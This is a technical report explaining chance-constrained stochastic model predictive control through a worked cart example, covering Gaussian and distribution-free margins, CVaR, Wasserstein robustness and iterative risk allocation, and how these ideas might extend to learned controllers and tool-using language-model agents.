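# Stochastic model predictive control and chance constraints for learned AI agents

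## What a chance constraint says and how model predictive control uses it

Stochastic model predictive control chooses a system's actions when its surroundings are partly random. A computer predicts several steps ahead and looks for the plan that best meets its objective while keeping the probability of a specified failure below a tolerance, ε. This limit on the probability is called a chance constraint. The computer carries out the first action of the plan, observes the result and plans again. Mesbah (2016), in *Stochastic Model Predictive Control*, lists building climate control, power generation, chemical processes and vehicle path planning among the method's uses.

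Engineers in those fields can often write equations for how their system moves and how random disturbances affect it. They often cannot do this for systems that learn from data, and nobody has such equations for software agents that run on language models. How much of the method applies to these systems depends on what its guarantees assume, so this section starts with the basic version.

### A cart, a wall and the planning cycle

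A cart moves along a line toward a wall at position 1. At step k it stands at x(k). A controller pushes it by a distance u(k), and a random bump w(k) adds to the push:

x(k+1) = x(k) + u(k) + w(k)

The bumps are independent and follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 0.1, so about two-thirds of them shift the cart by less than 0.1. The cart starts at 0 and should get close to the wall. Any position beyond 1 counts as a crash, and the designer accepts a 5% chance of a crash.

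The position is the state, which is everything about the present that affects what happens next. The push is the action, which control engineers also call the input, the bump is the disturbance, and the equation is the dynamics model. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, write the model's general form as x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k), w(k)), where f can be any function and the state can be a long list of numbers. A policy is a rule that maps what the controller has observed to its next action, for example "push by half the remaining distance". When the policy reacts to each new position, the cart and policy form a closed loop.

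Ideally, engineers would compute the best policy for every position the cart could reach. They seldom try because, as Mesbah explains, the computation grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Model predictive control (MPC) instead repeatedly solves a smaller problem, starting each time from the system's current state.

Suppose the cart's controller plans three steps ahead. From position 0, it might plan pushes of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1, aiming at 0.7 and leaving a margin of 0.3 for bumps. This plan has about a 4% chance of a crash at some point in the three steps, which is within the tolerance. The controller makes only the first push, and a bump of 0.12 leaves the cart at 0.42 instead of 0.3. The two remaining pushes would now cause a crash about 10% of the time, so the controller drops them and plans three new ones, say 0.1, 0.1 and 0.08, which bring the risk back to about 4%.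 It makes the first of these, measures the position and plans again. This repeated planning amounts to a policy, although nobody writes one down.

### The constraint and the limits it replaced

For a single step of the cart, the chance constraint reads

P( x(k) > 1 ) ≤ ε, with ε = 0.05

and in general P( g(x, u) > 0 ) ≤ ε, where g is any function of state and action that turns positive when the system breaks the limit. The probability depends on what the controller knows when it plans. The cart's old pushes carried a 4% risk before the bump and 10% after it, though the pushes themselves had not changed.

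Chance constraints came out of work in the 1950s by the operations researchers Abraham Charnes and William Cooper, who were scheduling heating-oil production for Standard Oil of New Jersey. Demand depended on the weather. *Cost Horizons and Certainty Equivalents* (Charnes, Cooper and Symonds, 1958) presented the scheduling model, and *Chance-Constrained Programming* (Charnes and Cooper, 1959) generalized the approach into a method for planning over time under uncertainty. The researchers had first treated the weather as an opponent in a game. According to *Selected Recent Developments in Chance-Constrained Programming* (Charnes, Cooper and colleagues, 1972), this credited nature with a "clairvoyant malevolence" that did not suit the weather. It also required more than the company could guarantee. The company aimed to meet all demand but had failed several times, when only extraordinary measures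 outside its control eased the shortage. The researchers wanted a rule that would hold "almost all, but not all, the time".

Robust MPC still plans for the worst case. It assumes that disturbances stay within a known range and requires the plan to work for every one of them. No plan can do this for the cart as described, because a Gaussian bump has no largest value. Even if the controller aims at 0.5, a single bump carries the cart past the wall about three times in ten million. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (2026) makes the same point about hard limits on actions, since a controller that reacts to Gaussian bumps has random actions too.

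Worst-case planning becomes possible if we cut off the noise distribution and assume that no bump exceeds 0.3. But a fixed plan of three pushes then has to aim at 0.1, rather than the chance-constrained plan's 0.7, because three bumps of 0.3 might come in a row. Under the original noise, three in a row of at least that size occur about twice in a billion tries. Later robust methods are less conservative because they allow for corrections along the way, but they still need the bound. Where a bound really exists and a crash would be intolerable, a worst-case limit gives a stronger guarantee than any chance constraint can.

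Limits on an average are common in reinforcement learning, where a system improves by trial and error against a numerical reward. In the usual form, given by Schoellig and colleagues, the expected total of some safety cost must stay below a budget d. How much protection this gives depends on how the cost is defined. If the only rule is that the cart's average position must not exceed 1, the controller may aim straight at the wall and cross it half the time. If the cost is the distance past the wall and the budget is 0.05, half of all runs could overshoot by 0.1, or one run in a hundred by 5. A limit on the average coincides with a limit on the probability of a crash only when the cost is 1 for a run that contains a crash and 0 for a run that does not, because the average cost is then the crash probability.

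A chance constraint counts failures but ignores how bad they are. It also lets the optimizer use the whole tolerance wherever failing improves the objective. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (2026) gives the example of a delivery task in which the standard controller takes a long, safe route on most runs and abandons the delivery on the others, which lowers the average of its cost function and still satisfies the constraint. This is a sensible trade where people can live with a violation, such as an office at 26 °C on a summer day when the target was 23 °C. Where a violation is irreversible, the designer has to know that the controller may plan to use the full 5% allowance, rather than fail only through bad luck.

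### One step or the whole run

The formula above limits the crash risk at one step. An individual chance constraint repeats it for each step separately:

P( x(k) > 1 ) ≤ ε for each k = 1, …, N

A joint chance constraint limits the probability that anything goes wrong at any point:

P( x(k) > 1 for at least one k from 1 to N ) ≤ ε

Over a long task, a limit on the risk at each step allows much more risk than the same limit on the whole task. If each of 100 steps carries an independent 1% risk of failure, the chance of completing them all without a failure is 0.99^100, or about 37%. A system that meets a 1% limit at every step can therefore fail in nearly two out of three runs.

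This calculation assumes that failures at different steps are independent. Without that assumption, a per-step limit of 1% is compatible with a risk for the whole run anywhere from 1% to 100%. The risk is 1% if a run that fails at one step fails at all of them, and 100% if no run ever fails at more than one step. This is why *Model Predictive Control with High-Probability Safety Guarantee for Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (2025) objects to controllers that impose the limit at each time point and then present it as a guarantee for the system. For a related reason, Calafiore (2026), in *Collective Tube Model Predictive Control With Distribution-Free Joint Safety Certificates*, treats the entire trajectory as a single event, because errors at neighbouring steps tend to move together and adding up separate risks ignores this.

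Joint constraints are nearly as old as the field. *Chance Constrained Programming with Joint Constraints* (Miller and Wagner, 1965) studied when such problems reduce to ordinary nonlinear optimization. Individual constraints have stayed popular because they are much easier to compute with. They are arguably the right choice for a limit like room temperature, where what matters is the share of time spent outside it. The joint form is the better match for a crash or a deleted database, where a single violation does the harm.

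Even a joint constraint on a plan limits only that plan's probability of failure. The controller discards most of each plan and makes another, and *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (2026) points out that this makes the closed loop's failure probability hard to assess, even when every plan satisfied its constraint.

### Tolerance and confidence

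So far the designer has known the distribution of the bumps. In practice someone has to estimate it from records, and which bumps get recorded is also random. An engineer who logs thirty bumps may happen to record only mild ones, conclude that the cart can safely go closer to the wall, and end up with a controller that crashes in 9% of runs, with no sign of the mistake in the calculation.

Guarantees computed from data therefore carry a second number, β:

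P( the controller's failure probability is at most ε ) ≥ 1 − β

The outer probability is over the random draw of the data, and 1 − β is the confidence. The tolerance ε applies to future runs of a controller that is already built. If a thousand teams each gather their own data and apply the same valid method with ε = 5% and β = 0.1%, on average at least 999 of them get a cart that crashes in at most 5% of runs. An unlucky team gets a cart with no bound on its crash rate and cannot know that it was unlucky. Calafiore likewise says of his own certificate that nobody can observe, after calibration, whether the favourable event occurred.

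Over the random draws of both the data and the bumps, the chance of a crash is at most ε + β, here 5.1%. This combined figure hides an important difference between the two risks. The bumps are drawn afresh on every run, but the data were drawn only once, so if the data were misleading, the resulting error affects every run of that controller and of every copy.

Papers use "tolerance" and "confidence" inconsistently. Schoellig and colleagues call the 1 − ε of a chance constraint a "confidence level", and some papers use δ for the tolerance while others use it for what this report calls β. In this report, "tolerance" always refers to the bad event and "confidence" to the data.

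### Three things "learned" can mean

In the version closest to the cart example, the controller still plans, but its dynamics model comes from data. The engineer may not know how far a given push moves the cart or how large the bumps are, and so estimates both from logged positions and pushes. The fitted model can be a straight line, a neural network or a Gaussian process, which predicts an outcome along with the uncertainty of that prediction. The controller can use the same chance constraint as before, but the probability in it now comes from the fitted model and can be wrong. Schoellig and colleagues show fitted models that give wrong predictions with low uncertainty in a region without data, because the engineer chose the wrong type of curve.

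A neural network can also be the policy itself. It maps the position directly to a push without planning at run time, so no planner can impose a constraint. Training might reward it for good outcomes, or teach it to imitate a human or a slower planning controller. Schoellig and colleagues compare what different learning methods guarantee about the closed loop, and they list "none intrinsic" for reinforcement learning without a dynamics model. Any bound on such a policy has to come from its training, from tests, or from a separate component that checks its actions.

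The newest kind is a language model that calls tools. The model reads text and produces a command such as "run this query" or "delete this file". Other software executes the command and returns the result to the model as more text. *PowerDAG* (2026), which describes an agent for analysing electricity distribution grids, treats this as a control loop in which the environment has a state, each tool call is an action, and the agent gets back an observation. It also separates tools that only read the state from tools that write to it.

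Researchers disagree about which part of this loop is the controller. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) treats the language model as the controller and the software around it as the system it controls. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) treats the harness as the controller. The harness is the software that assembles the text the model sees, passes on its tool calls and decides when to retry or stop.

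The disagreement matters in practice. Zhang and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of the tasks in a software-engineering benchmark under one harness and 55.4% under another. These coding success rates don't directly measure harm, but a failure probability is also a property of the whole loop, so a figure measured under one harness may not hold under another. The policy here therefore means the model together with the code that selects its input.

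The state is harder to define than the policy. The cart's state is one number, but an agent's natural state is its full transcript, along with every file, account and database it can access. Two runs are unlikely to pass through the same state. Baheri and Wei replace this state with a short list of yes-or-no facts, such as whether the agent currently has permission to write. Until someone chooses that list, there is no table of states and outcomes in which to look up the probability that the next tool call does damage.

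## Turning a chance constraint into a solvable problem

To use a chance constraint, an optimizer needs the failure probability of every plan it considers. That probability is the integral of the disturbances' probability density over every combination of disturbances that ends in a crash. For one push of the cart, a table of the Gaussian distribution gives the answer, but with a hundred disturbances the integral has a hundred dimensions. Nemirovski and Shapiro (2006), in *Convex Approximations of Chance Constrained Programs*, cite a result for a simple case, a limit on a weighted sum of independent disturbances that are each uniform on an interval. Even in this case, no algorithm can compute the probability efficiently to high accuracy unless P = NP, which most computer scientists believe is false. Simulation can estimate the probability, but it needs more runs as the tolerance shrinks, because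 the failures it has to count become rarer.

The second obstacle is the shape of the set of allowed plans. Optimizers are fast and reliable on convex problems, where every point on the straight line between two allowed plans is also allowed. A chance constraint can break this property. Suppose the cart has to choose a parking position. On 4% of days a barrier blocks everything beyond 0.3, and on another 4% water covers everything below 0.6. With a tolerance of 5%, the cart may park at 0.2, where only the water can stop it, or at 0.7, where only the barrier can. It may not park halfway between them, at 0.45, because it would fail there on 8% of days.

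A solver has to choose which scenarios may violate the constraint, and the number of possible choices grows rapidly with the number of scenarios. Jiang and Chen note in *Tightening CVaR Approximations via Scenario-Wise Scaling for Chance-Constrained Programming* (2026) that the problem is NP-hard even when every scenario imposes only linear limits. Some families of distributions guarantee a convex feasible set, and some probabilities are easy to compute, but Nemirovski and Shapiro call the combination a "rare commodity". Gaussian disturbances in a linear system are the best-known case with both.

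### The Gaussian margin

Take one step of the cart. Before the bump arrives, the controller knows the average position it is aiming at, m = x(0) + u, and the standard deviation of the bump, σ = 0.1. The cart crashes if the bump exceeds the remaining distance 1 − m. Writing Φ(z) for the probability that a standard Gaussian variable stays below z, we get

P( x(1) > 1 ) = P( w > 1 − m ) = 1 − Φ( (1 − m)/σ )

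This is at most ε exactly when

m ≤ 1 − σ Φ⁻¹(1 − ε)

where Φ⁻¹(1 − ε) is the quantile, the value that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds with probability ε. The probability has disappeared from the problem. What remains is an ordinary limit on the average position, stricter than the real one by a fixed margin, which is the simplest form of constraint tightening. At ε = 5% the quantile is 1.645, so the cart may aim at 0.84. At 0.1% it is 3.09 and the cart may aim at 0.69.

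The same steps work for a state with many components, provided the dynamics and the limit are linear. The formula then uses the standard deviation of the combination of components that the limit restricts. This standard deviation usually grows with the look-ahead. Three steps ahead, the cart's is √3 × 0.1, or 0.17, and the 5% margin is 0.28. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control using Initial State and Variance Interpolation* (2023) derives the formula for an MPC problem and notes that the tightening is exact, so it is no stricter than the chance constraint requires. But if the optimizer can influence the variance as well as the mean, the square root in the formula makes the problem non-convex again.

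Nonlinear dynamics spoil the exactness, because a Gaussian bump that passes through a nonlinear function is no longer Gaussian. Landgraf, Völz and Graichen (2024), in *A software framework for stochastic model predictive control of nonlinear continuous-time systems*, handle this by predicting only the mean and variance of the constraint function, for example by linearizing the dynamics or by following a few well-chosen sample points. Their controller then requires

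mean + z × standard deviation ≤ 0

and can do so at millisecond intervals. The multiplier z depends on what the designer assumes about the distribution. The mean and variance are themselves approximations here, so even a correct z no longer gives a strict guarantee.

### What it costs not to know the tail

Suppose the engineer knows the mean and standard deviation of the bumps but nothing else about them. Cantelli's inequality still bounds the crash probability. Let t = 1 − m be the distance to the wall and let s be any positive number. If w ≥ t, then (w + s)² ≥ (t + s)². A nonnegative quantity with a given average can't often be much larger than that average, so

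P( w ≥ t ) ≤ E[(w + s)²] / (t + s)² = (σ² + s²) / (t + s)²

The choice s = σ²/t makes the right-hand side smallest and gives

P( w ≥ t ) ≤ σ² / (σ² + t²)

Setting this equal to ε and solving for t gives the margin t = σ √((1 − ε)/ε). *An MPC approach to output-feedback control of stochastic linear discrete-time systems* (Farina, Giulioni and colleagues, 2014) builds this margin into an MPC controller. When the noise is known to be Gaussian, it replaces the factor √((1 − ε)/ε) with the Gaussian quantile and leaves the rest of the constraint unchanged.

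Designers often know a little more than the mean and variance. If the distribution is symmetric, Landgraf and colleagues use the multiplier √(1/(2ε)). If it has a single peak, a refinement of Cantelli's inequality cuts the bound on the tail probability to four-ninths of its value. Priore and Oishi (2023), in *Chance Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control for Arbitrarily Disturbed LTI Systems*, use this refinement to plan satellite rendezvous under non-Gaussian disturbances. For one step of the cart, the four assumptions give these margins, in standard deviations:

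| What the engineer knows about the bump | Margin at 5% | Cart may aim at | Margin at 0.1% | Cart may aim at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 1.645 | 0.84 | 3.09 | 0.69 |
| Single peak | 2.81 | 0.72 | 21.1 | −1.11 |
| Symmetric | 3.16 | 0.68 | 22.4 | −1.24 |
| Mean and standard deviation only | 4.36 | 0.56 | 31.6 | −2.16 |

If the allowed probability of violation is 5%, not knowing the shape of the distribution multiplies the safety margin by less than three. At 0.1% it multiplies the margin by ten, and the cart, which starts at 0, would have to back up more than two units, away from the wall.

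The margin is about as small as it can be if we know only the bump's mean and standard deviation. Consider a bump that throws the cart forward by 3.16 once in a thousand steps and otherwise pulls it back by 0.003. Like the Gaussian bump, it has mean zero and standard deviation 0.1. With any smaller margin, a slightly smaller and slightly more frequent jump would violate the chance constraint. The Gaussian controller can go to 0.69 only because its design assumes that such jumps don't happen.

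That assumption is also the hardest to check with data. Thirty logged bumps give a rough estimate of the standard deviation but almost no information about events that occur once in a thousand steps. The single-peak assumption is hard to check for the same reason. Priore and Oishi recommend checking it on at least about ten thousand samples when no proof is available. Only about ten of those would fall in the outermost 0.1%, where a small second peak could go unnoticed.

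Cantelli's margin requires a finite variance, which some heavy-tailed distributions lack, and it uses the true mean and variance rather than estimates. *Chance Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control Based on Sample Statistics* (2023) derives a corresponding margin for a mean and standard deviation computed from samples. This margin approaches Cantelli's as the number of samples grows.

### Convex approximations

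The margins so far use only a mean and a standard deviation. Nemirovski and Shapiro found a more general way to replace a chance constraint with a convex one. Let the loss Z be a number that turns positive when the system breaks the limit, such as Z = x − 1 for the cart. The failure probability is then the average of a step function that equals 0 when Z ≤ 0 and jumps to 1 when Z > 0. The jump is what makes the problem non-convex. Nemirovski and Shapiro replace the step with a convex function ψ that never decreases, equals 1 at zero and lies on or above the step everywhere. For any t > 0,

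P( Z > 0 ) ≤ E[ ψ(Z/t) ]

so every plan that keeps the right-hand side at or below ε satisfies the chance constraint. The optimizer can choose t together with the plan, and the problem stays convex as long as Z is a convex function of the plan. The approximation is conservative: it may reject acceptable plans but never accepts a bad one.

The lower ψ is, the less it wastes. A convex function lies above its tangent at zero, and ψ can't be negative, so the best choice (up to rescaling) is the hinge ψ(z) = max(0, 1 + z). Substituting it and rearranging gives the constraint

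CVaR(Z) ≤ 0, where CVaR(Z) = min over τ of { τ + E[ max(0, Z − τ) ] / ε }

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average loss in the worst ε share of outcomes. The minimizing τ is the value at risk, the loss at which that worst share begins, and the second term adds the average excess beyond it. The original chance constraint requires only that the value at risk be at most zero. Since the average loss in the worst share is at least as large as the value at risk, the CVaR constraint implies the chance constraint. Nemirovski and Shapiro credit the idea of using CVaR this way to R. Tyrrell Rockafellar and Stanislav Uryasev.

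For the cart with Gaussian bumps, the CVaR margin at 5% is 2.06 standard deviations instead of 1.645. The cart then crashes on about 2% of steps, less than half the 5% allowed.

The other important choice is the exponential, ψ(z) = exp(z). It lies above the hinge, so the bound is looser. *A Sigmoidal Approximation for Chance-Constrained Nonlinear Programs* (2020) identifies the result as the entropic value at risk, which is never smaller than CVaR. On the cart, the margin rises to 2.45 standard deviations at 5% and 3.72 at 0.1%. But the exponential bound can be much easier to compute. The exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, and if the disturbances are independent, the average of that product is the product of the averages, so a hundred-dimensional integral splits into a hundred one-dimensional ones. CVaR has no such shortcut. Some methods for fine-tuning language models also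 use an exponential bound.

If independent disturbances average zero and each stays within a range ±r, the exponential bound needs no further knowledge of their shape. For the sum of N of them it gives the margin

r √N × √( 2 ln(1/ε) )

while a worst-case plan needs r N. With bumps of at most 0.3 and a tolerance of 5%, a worst-case plan has the smaller margin up to five steps ahead. At a hundred steps the worst case requires a margin of 30 and the exponential bound 7.3. Going from 5% to 0.1% raises the latter only to about 11, because the tolerance enters through the square root of a logarithm. Cantelli's margin is so much larger at small tolerances because it rules out neither huge disturbances nor disturbances that all push the same way at once. If the bumps do come in correlated runs, as gusts of wind might, the exponential formula doesn't apply.

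Nemirovski and Shapiro tested their exponential approximation on an invented investment problem. The task was to divide one dollar between cash and 64 risky assets so as to maximize the profit level that the portfolio would reach with 95% probability. The returns had tails too heavy for the method, so they first rounded the returns down. The approximation gave a profit level of 5.9%, and the portfolio fell short of it in only 0.2% of 10,000 simulations, far below the permitted 5%. They then raised the nominal tolerance to 30%, using simulation to check that the portfolio still met the 5% limit. The profit level rose to 6.9%, and the portfolio fell short of it in 4.3% of simulations. They estimated that no portfolio could have achieved a profit level above 8.0%. Worst-case planning would have left everything in cash.

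This kind of tuning recovers much of the performance lost to a conservative bound. It requires measuring the actual failure rate, though, so it is least useful when the tolerated failure probability is very small and simulation would need an enormous number of runs.

### How often against how badly

CVaR is a computational substitute for the chance constraint, but it also reflects how severe failures are, which the chance constraint ignores. Imagine two delivery robots whose owner counts any run with more than $100 of damage as a failure and accepts a 5% failure rate. Both robots satisfy this constraint because each does no damage on 96% of runs. On the remaining 4%, the first does $110 of damage and the second does $100,000.

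Both robots have the same failure probability and meet the chance constraint. Their value at risk is also the same, $0, because fewer than 5% of runs do any damage. CVaR is the average damage over the worst 5% of runs, which are the 4% with damage and another 1% without. It is $88 for the first robot and $80,000 for the second, so only the first meets a CVaR limit of $100.

Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, argue on these grounds that chance constraints suit yes-or-no events such as collisions, and that robots facing a range of costs need a measure like CVaR. They also argue that the measured risk of running two robots together should never exceed the sum of their separate risks. Value at risk can violate this condition. If two robots each have an independent 4% chance of doing $110 of damage, each has a value at risk of $0 at the 5% level. But at least one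 does damage on almost 8% of runs, so their combined value at risk is $110. According to Majumdar and Pavone, the banking regulators on the Basel Committee replaced value at risk with CVaR in their guidelines for assessing market risk in 2014.

*A Scenario-Based Approach for Stochastic Economic Model Predictive Control* (Arastou, Carè and colleagues, 2025) applies a limit of this kind to an MPC controller for the pumps of a water network. A controller that minimizes the average electricity bill can still produce an unacceptable bill when prices spike. The paper's controller minimizes the average bill while capping the mean bill over the k most expensive sampled price scenarios.

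Whether CVaR's sensitivity to the size of losses is an advantage depends on what the losses represent. Multiplying the loss in one scenario by a thousand leaves the chance constraint unchanged, because the same scenarios still cross zero, but it can change the CVaR greatly. Jiang and Chen consider this a source of needless caution and rescale the scenarios to bring the CVaR solution closer to that of the chance constraint. If the losses are repair bills, rescaling would discard their relative sizes, which the owner wanted to take into account.

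CVaR adds nothing for a yes-or-no event. If a failure has a loss of 1, a success has a loss of 0, and the failure probability p is below ε, then the CVaR is p/ε, so limiting it only sets another tolerance for p. CVaR adds something only if someone states how much worse one failure is than another, which is easy for repair bills but hard for harms such as a leaked medical record.

CVaR is also hard to estimate. Suppose the second robot did its $100,000 of damage on only one run in ten thousand. Its CVaR at the 5% level would be $200, still over the limit. But a thousand-run test would miss the event about nine times in ten, giving an estimated CVaR of $0. *Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part 1)* (2019) warns that CVaR computed from samples may not be a safe approximation of a chance constraint, even though the exact CVaR always is.

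### Guarding against a wrong distribution

A distributionally robust chance constraint guards against errors in an estimated distribution, P̂. It requires the failure probability to stay within the tolerance for a whole set of distributions:

Q( Z > 0 ) ≤ ε for every distribution Q in the set

Cantelli's margin is one example, where the set contains all distributions with a given mean and variance. *Chance-Constrained Optimization under Limited Distributional Information* (Küçükyavuz and Jiang, 2021) reviews such sets and sample-based methods. A popular alternative is the set of all distributions within a radius ρ of P̂, usually measured by the Wasserstein distance. If we picture two distributions as heaps of sand, this is the smallest average distance the sand has to travel to turn one heap into the other.

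What does a given radius cost? Imagine an adversary who may rearrange the sand as long as the average grain moves no more than ρ. To push the crash probability up to ε, the adversary can leave most of the heap alone and move only the ε share that is closest to the wall or already past it. The budget can move that share by an average of ρ/ε. The cart is therefore safe against the whole set if, under P̂,

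CVaR(Z) ≤ −ρ/ε

This is the earlier CVaR constraint with an extra margin of ρ/ε. A radius of 0.001, a hundredth of the bump's standard deviation, adds 0.02 at a tolerance of 5%. At a tolerance of 0.1%, the same radius adds 1, the distance from the cart's starting point to the wall. As with Cantelli's inequality, small tolerances require large margins, because a tiny change in the distribution can put a rare disaster in the tail.

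This condition is convex, but it rejects some plans that meet the robust chance constraint. Enforcing the robust constraint exactly generally requires a mixed-integer program, which has yes-or-no variables as well as continuous ones. Shen and Jiang (2021), in *Convex Chance-Constrained Programs with Wasserstein Ambiguity*, identify conditions under which the set of plans that meet the robust constraint is convex.

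The textbook way to choose the radius is to make it large enough that the set contains the true distribution with confidence 1 − β. For the cart, the distribution of thirty logged bumps is typically about 0.02 from the true one, and a radius of that size adds 0.4 to the margin at 5%. With ten thousand bumps, the distance falls to about 0.001. A radius that must hold with 99.9% confidence has to be larger than these typical distances. Disturbances with many components can require much more data, because in d dimensions (for d above 2) the distance can shrink as slowly as N^(−1/d). With ten components, halving the radius can take a thousand times as much data.

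Engineers therefore often choose the radius by trial. They solve the problem for several radii, test each solution on held-out data, and keep the smallest radius that meets the tolerance. This gives far less cautious plans, but the radius no longer comes with a confidence level, and certifying the chosen plan requires fresh data.

Both procedures assume that future disturbances will come from the same distribution as the recorded ones. An engineer who expects the distribution to shift, say because the cart is moving to a rougher floor, can enlarge the radius. However, the engineer can't determine how much to enlarge it from data recorded on the old floor, even with more of that data.

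## Dividing one failure probability among many steps

The Gaussian margin covers only one limit at one step, while a joint chance constraint covers every step of a plan. The cart's positions at different steps depend on many of the same bumps, so computing the exact probability of a crash during the plan again requires an integral with one dimension per step. Engineers usually avoid this integral by dividing the total allowed crash probability among the steps and giving each step its own margin.

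Boole's inequality, also known as the union bound, justifies the division. Let A(k) be the event that the cart is past the wall at step k. Then

P( A(1) or A(2) or … or A(N) ) ≤ P( A(1) ) + P( A(2) ) + … + P( A(N) )

The left-hand side is the share of runs with at least one violation, and the right-hand side is the average number of violations per run. A run with one violation adds the same amount to both sides, but a run with five adds five times as much to the right as to the left, so the right-hand side is never smaller.

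The designer can therefore pick a tolerance δ(k) for each step and require

P( x(k) > 1 ) ≤ δ(k) for each k, with δ(1) + … + δ(N) ≤ ε

Every plan that meets these separate constraints also meets the joint one. With Gaussian bumps, each of them becomes a limit on the average position m(k):

m(k) ≤ 1 − σ(k) Φ⁻¹(1 − δ(k))

where σ(k) is the standard deviation of the position at step k. Choosing the δ(k) is risk allocation. Boole's inequality assumes neither independence nor any particular distribution, so it applies just as well to the steps of a language-model pipeline as to a cart.

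A system with several limits at each step needs a tolerance for every limit at every step. It can also have more than one total failure probability. *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (Ono, Williams and Blackmore, 2014) describes a personal aircraft that is allowed a 1% chance of missing its destinations or its schedule, but only a 0.0001% chance of entering a storm or a no-fly zone. Because the totals are separate, the planner can't use the 1% allowance to risk entering a storm to save time.

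### The cart over twenty steps

Suppose the cart must follow a plan of 20 pushes fixed in advance, with a total tolerance of 5%. Only its final position matters, and the pushes can be of any size. Without corrections, the bumps accumulate, and by step 20 the standard deviation of the position is √20 × 0.1, or about 0.45.

An equal split gives each step a failure probability of 0.25%. The corresponding Gaussian quantile is 2.81, so the margin at the last step is about 1.26. The cart's planned position at that step can therefore be no further than −0.26, which is behind its starting point.

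But if the cart is near the wall only at the end, the earlier steps don't need most of their allowance. Giving almost the whole 5% to the last step lowers the quantile to about 1.645 and the margin to about 0.74, so the cart can now aim at 0.26.

This is valid only if the risks at the first 19 steps are negligible, which depends on the plan. Suppose the cart backs up to −0.5 with its first push, waits there, and makes a single push of 0.76 at the end. The risks at the first 19 steps then add up to 0.08%, and the final margin is still 0.74 after rounding. If the cart waits at its starting point instead, those risks add up to 5.0%. This uses up the whole tolerance before the last push, even though the plan keeps the cart a full unit from the wall until then.

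### Moving unused risk to where it helps

Ono and Williams (2008), in *Efficient Motion Planning Algorithm for Stochastic Dynamic Systems with Constraints on Probability*, compare the problem to driving a racing car. A good driver passes close to the wall at a corner, where this saves time, and stays well away from it on the straight, where it would save nothing. Their algorithm, iterative risk allocation, looks for such places automatically:

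1. Divide the total tolerance equally.
2. Compute the margins and solve the resulting ordinary planning problem.
3. Sort the limits into binding ones, where the plan runs right up to the tightened limit, and slack ones, where it stays clear.
4. Compute the actual risk of violating each slack limit under the current plan. Lower that limit's tolerance part of the way toward this figure.
5. Divide the tolerance that this frees equally among the binding limits.
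6. Plan again, and stop when the objective no longer improves.

In step 4, the new tolerance is α times the old one plus (1 − α) times the actual risk, where α is a number between 0 and 1. With α = 0.3, and with the cart waiting at −0.5 until its last push, the first four rounds go as follows:

| Round | Tolerance of steps 1–19 together | Tolerance of step 20 | Final margin | Cart may aim at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
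| 1 | 4.75% | 0.25% | 1.26 | −0.26 |
| 2 | 1.48% | 3.52% | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 0.50% | 4.50% | 0.76 | 0.24 |
| 4 | 0.21% | 4.79% | 0.74 | 0.26 |

No round can make the plan worse. After step 4, each slack limit's tolerance still exceeds the current plan's risk there, so the current plan remains feasible. Step 5 then relaxes the binding limits, which can only add feasible plans.

The algorithm may stop short of the best allocation because it takes risk only from slack limits. It halts once every limit binds, even if shifting risk from one binding limit to another would improve the plan. Ono and Williams proved in *Iterative Risk Allocation* that finding the best allocation is itself a convex problem for linear systems with Gaussian noise, a convex objective and a total tolerance of at most 50%. This is because the margin is a convex function of the tolerance. It grows without bound as the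 tolerance approaches zero, and each further bit of risk reduces it by less than the last. On 237 random test problems, the subgradient method, a standard method for convex problems, took 26 to 31 seconds on average. Iterative risk allocation took a third of a second and found slightly better plans on average, because the subgradient method had not converged after its 300 iterations.

The original test of the algorithm was a simulated underwater vehicle that had to stay as close as possible to the seafloor of Monterey Bay. It planned 20 steps of five seconds each, with a 5% tolerance for hitting the bottom. Ono and Williams compared three planners:

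| Planner | Average height above the seafloor | Actual failure probability | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ellipsoidal relaxation | 99.3 m | below 0.001% | 1.9 s |
| Iterative risk allocation | 55.2 m | 3.7% | 4.1 s |
| Particle control, 20 samples | 51.1 m | 8.5% | 481 s |

Ellipsoidal relaxation requires the plan to be safe for every error inside an ellipsoid that contains the random errors with 95% probability. This is much stricter than the 5% tolerance requires, and the vehicle stayed almost twice as high as it needed to. Particle control, which plans against sampled disturbances, flew lowest but broke the constraint, because 20 samples are too few to estimate a 5% risk reliably. The best plan that respects the tolerance must lie between 51.1 and 55.2 metres, so dividing the risk by Boole's inequality raised the vehicle by less than a tenth.

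The algorithm needs a feasible plan to start from, and an equal split may not provide one. If the cart's task required it to aim at 0.1 or beyond, the first round would fail, even though another allocation would let it aim at 0.26. Dai, Schaffert and colleagues (2018), in *Chance Constrained Motion Planning for High-Dimensional Robots*, addressed this problem for seven-joint robot arms. Their planner starts from a path that ignores the noise and may exceed the allocated risk at some points. It then moves unused risk to those points and pushes the path away from obstacles there.

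### When the sum is far too high

The gap between the sum of the risks and the true risk depends on how failures at different steps are related. Ono and colleagues note that the sum is exact if no run violates more than one limit, and N times too high if every run that violates one limit violates all N. Independent failures are close to the first case. For example, twenty independent risks of 0.25% sum to 5%, while the true joint risk is 4.88%.

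Ono and colleagues argue that most practical problems are nearer to the favourable extreme, because hitting an obstacle at one step doesn't usually imply hitting it at others. This is plausible for a vehicle that passes separate obstacles and corrects its course on the way, but it is wrong for the cart with a fixed plan. If the plan is for the cart to stay at 0 for all 20 steps, the separate risks add up to 6.3%, so a planner that uses Boole's inequality rejects the plan, even though the true probability of crossing the wall is about 1.8%. The sum is too high because a cart that has drifted past the wall usually stays there for a while, and the same accident is counted again at each step.

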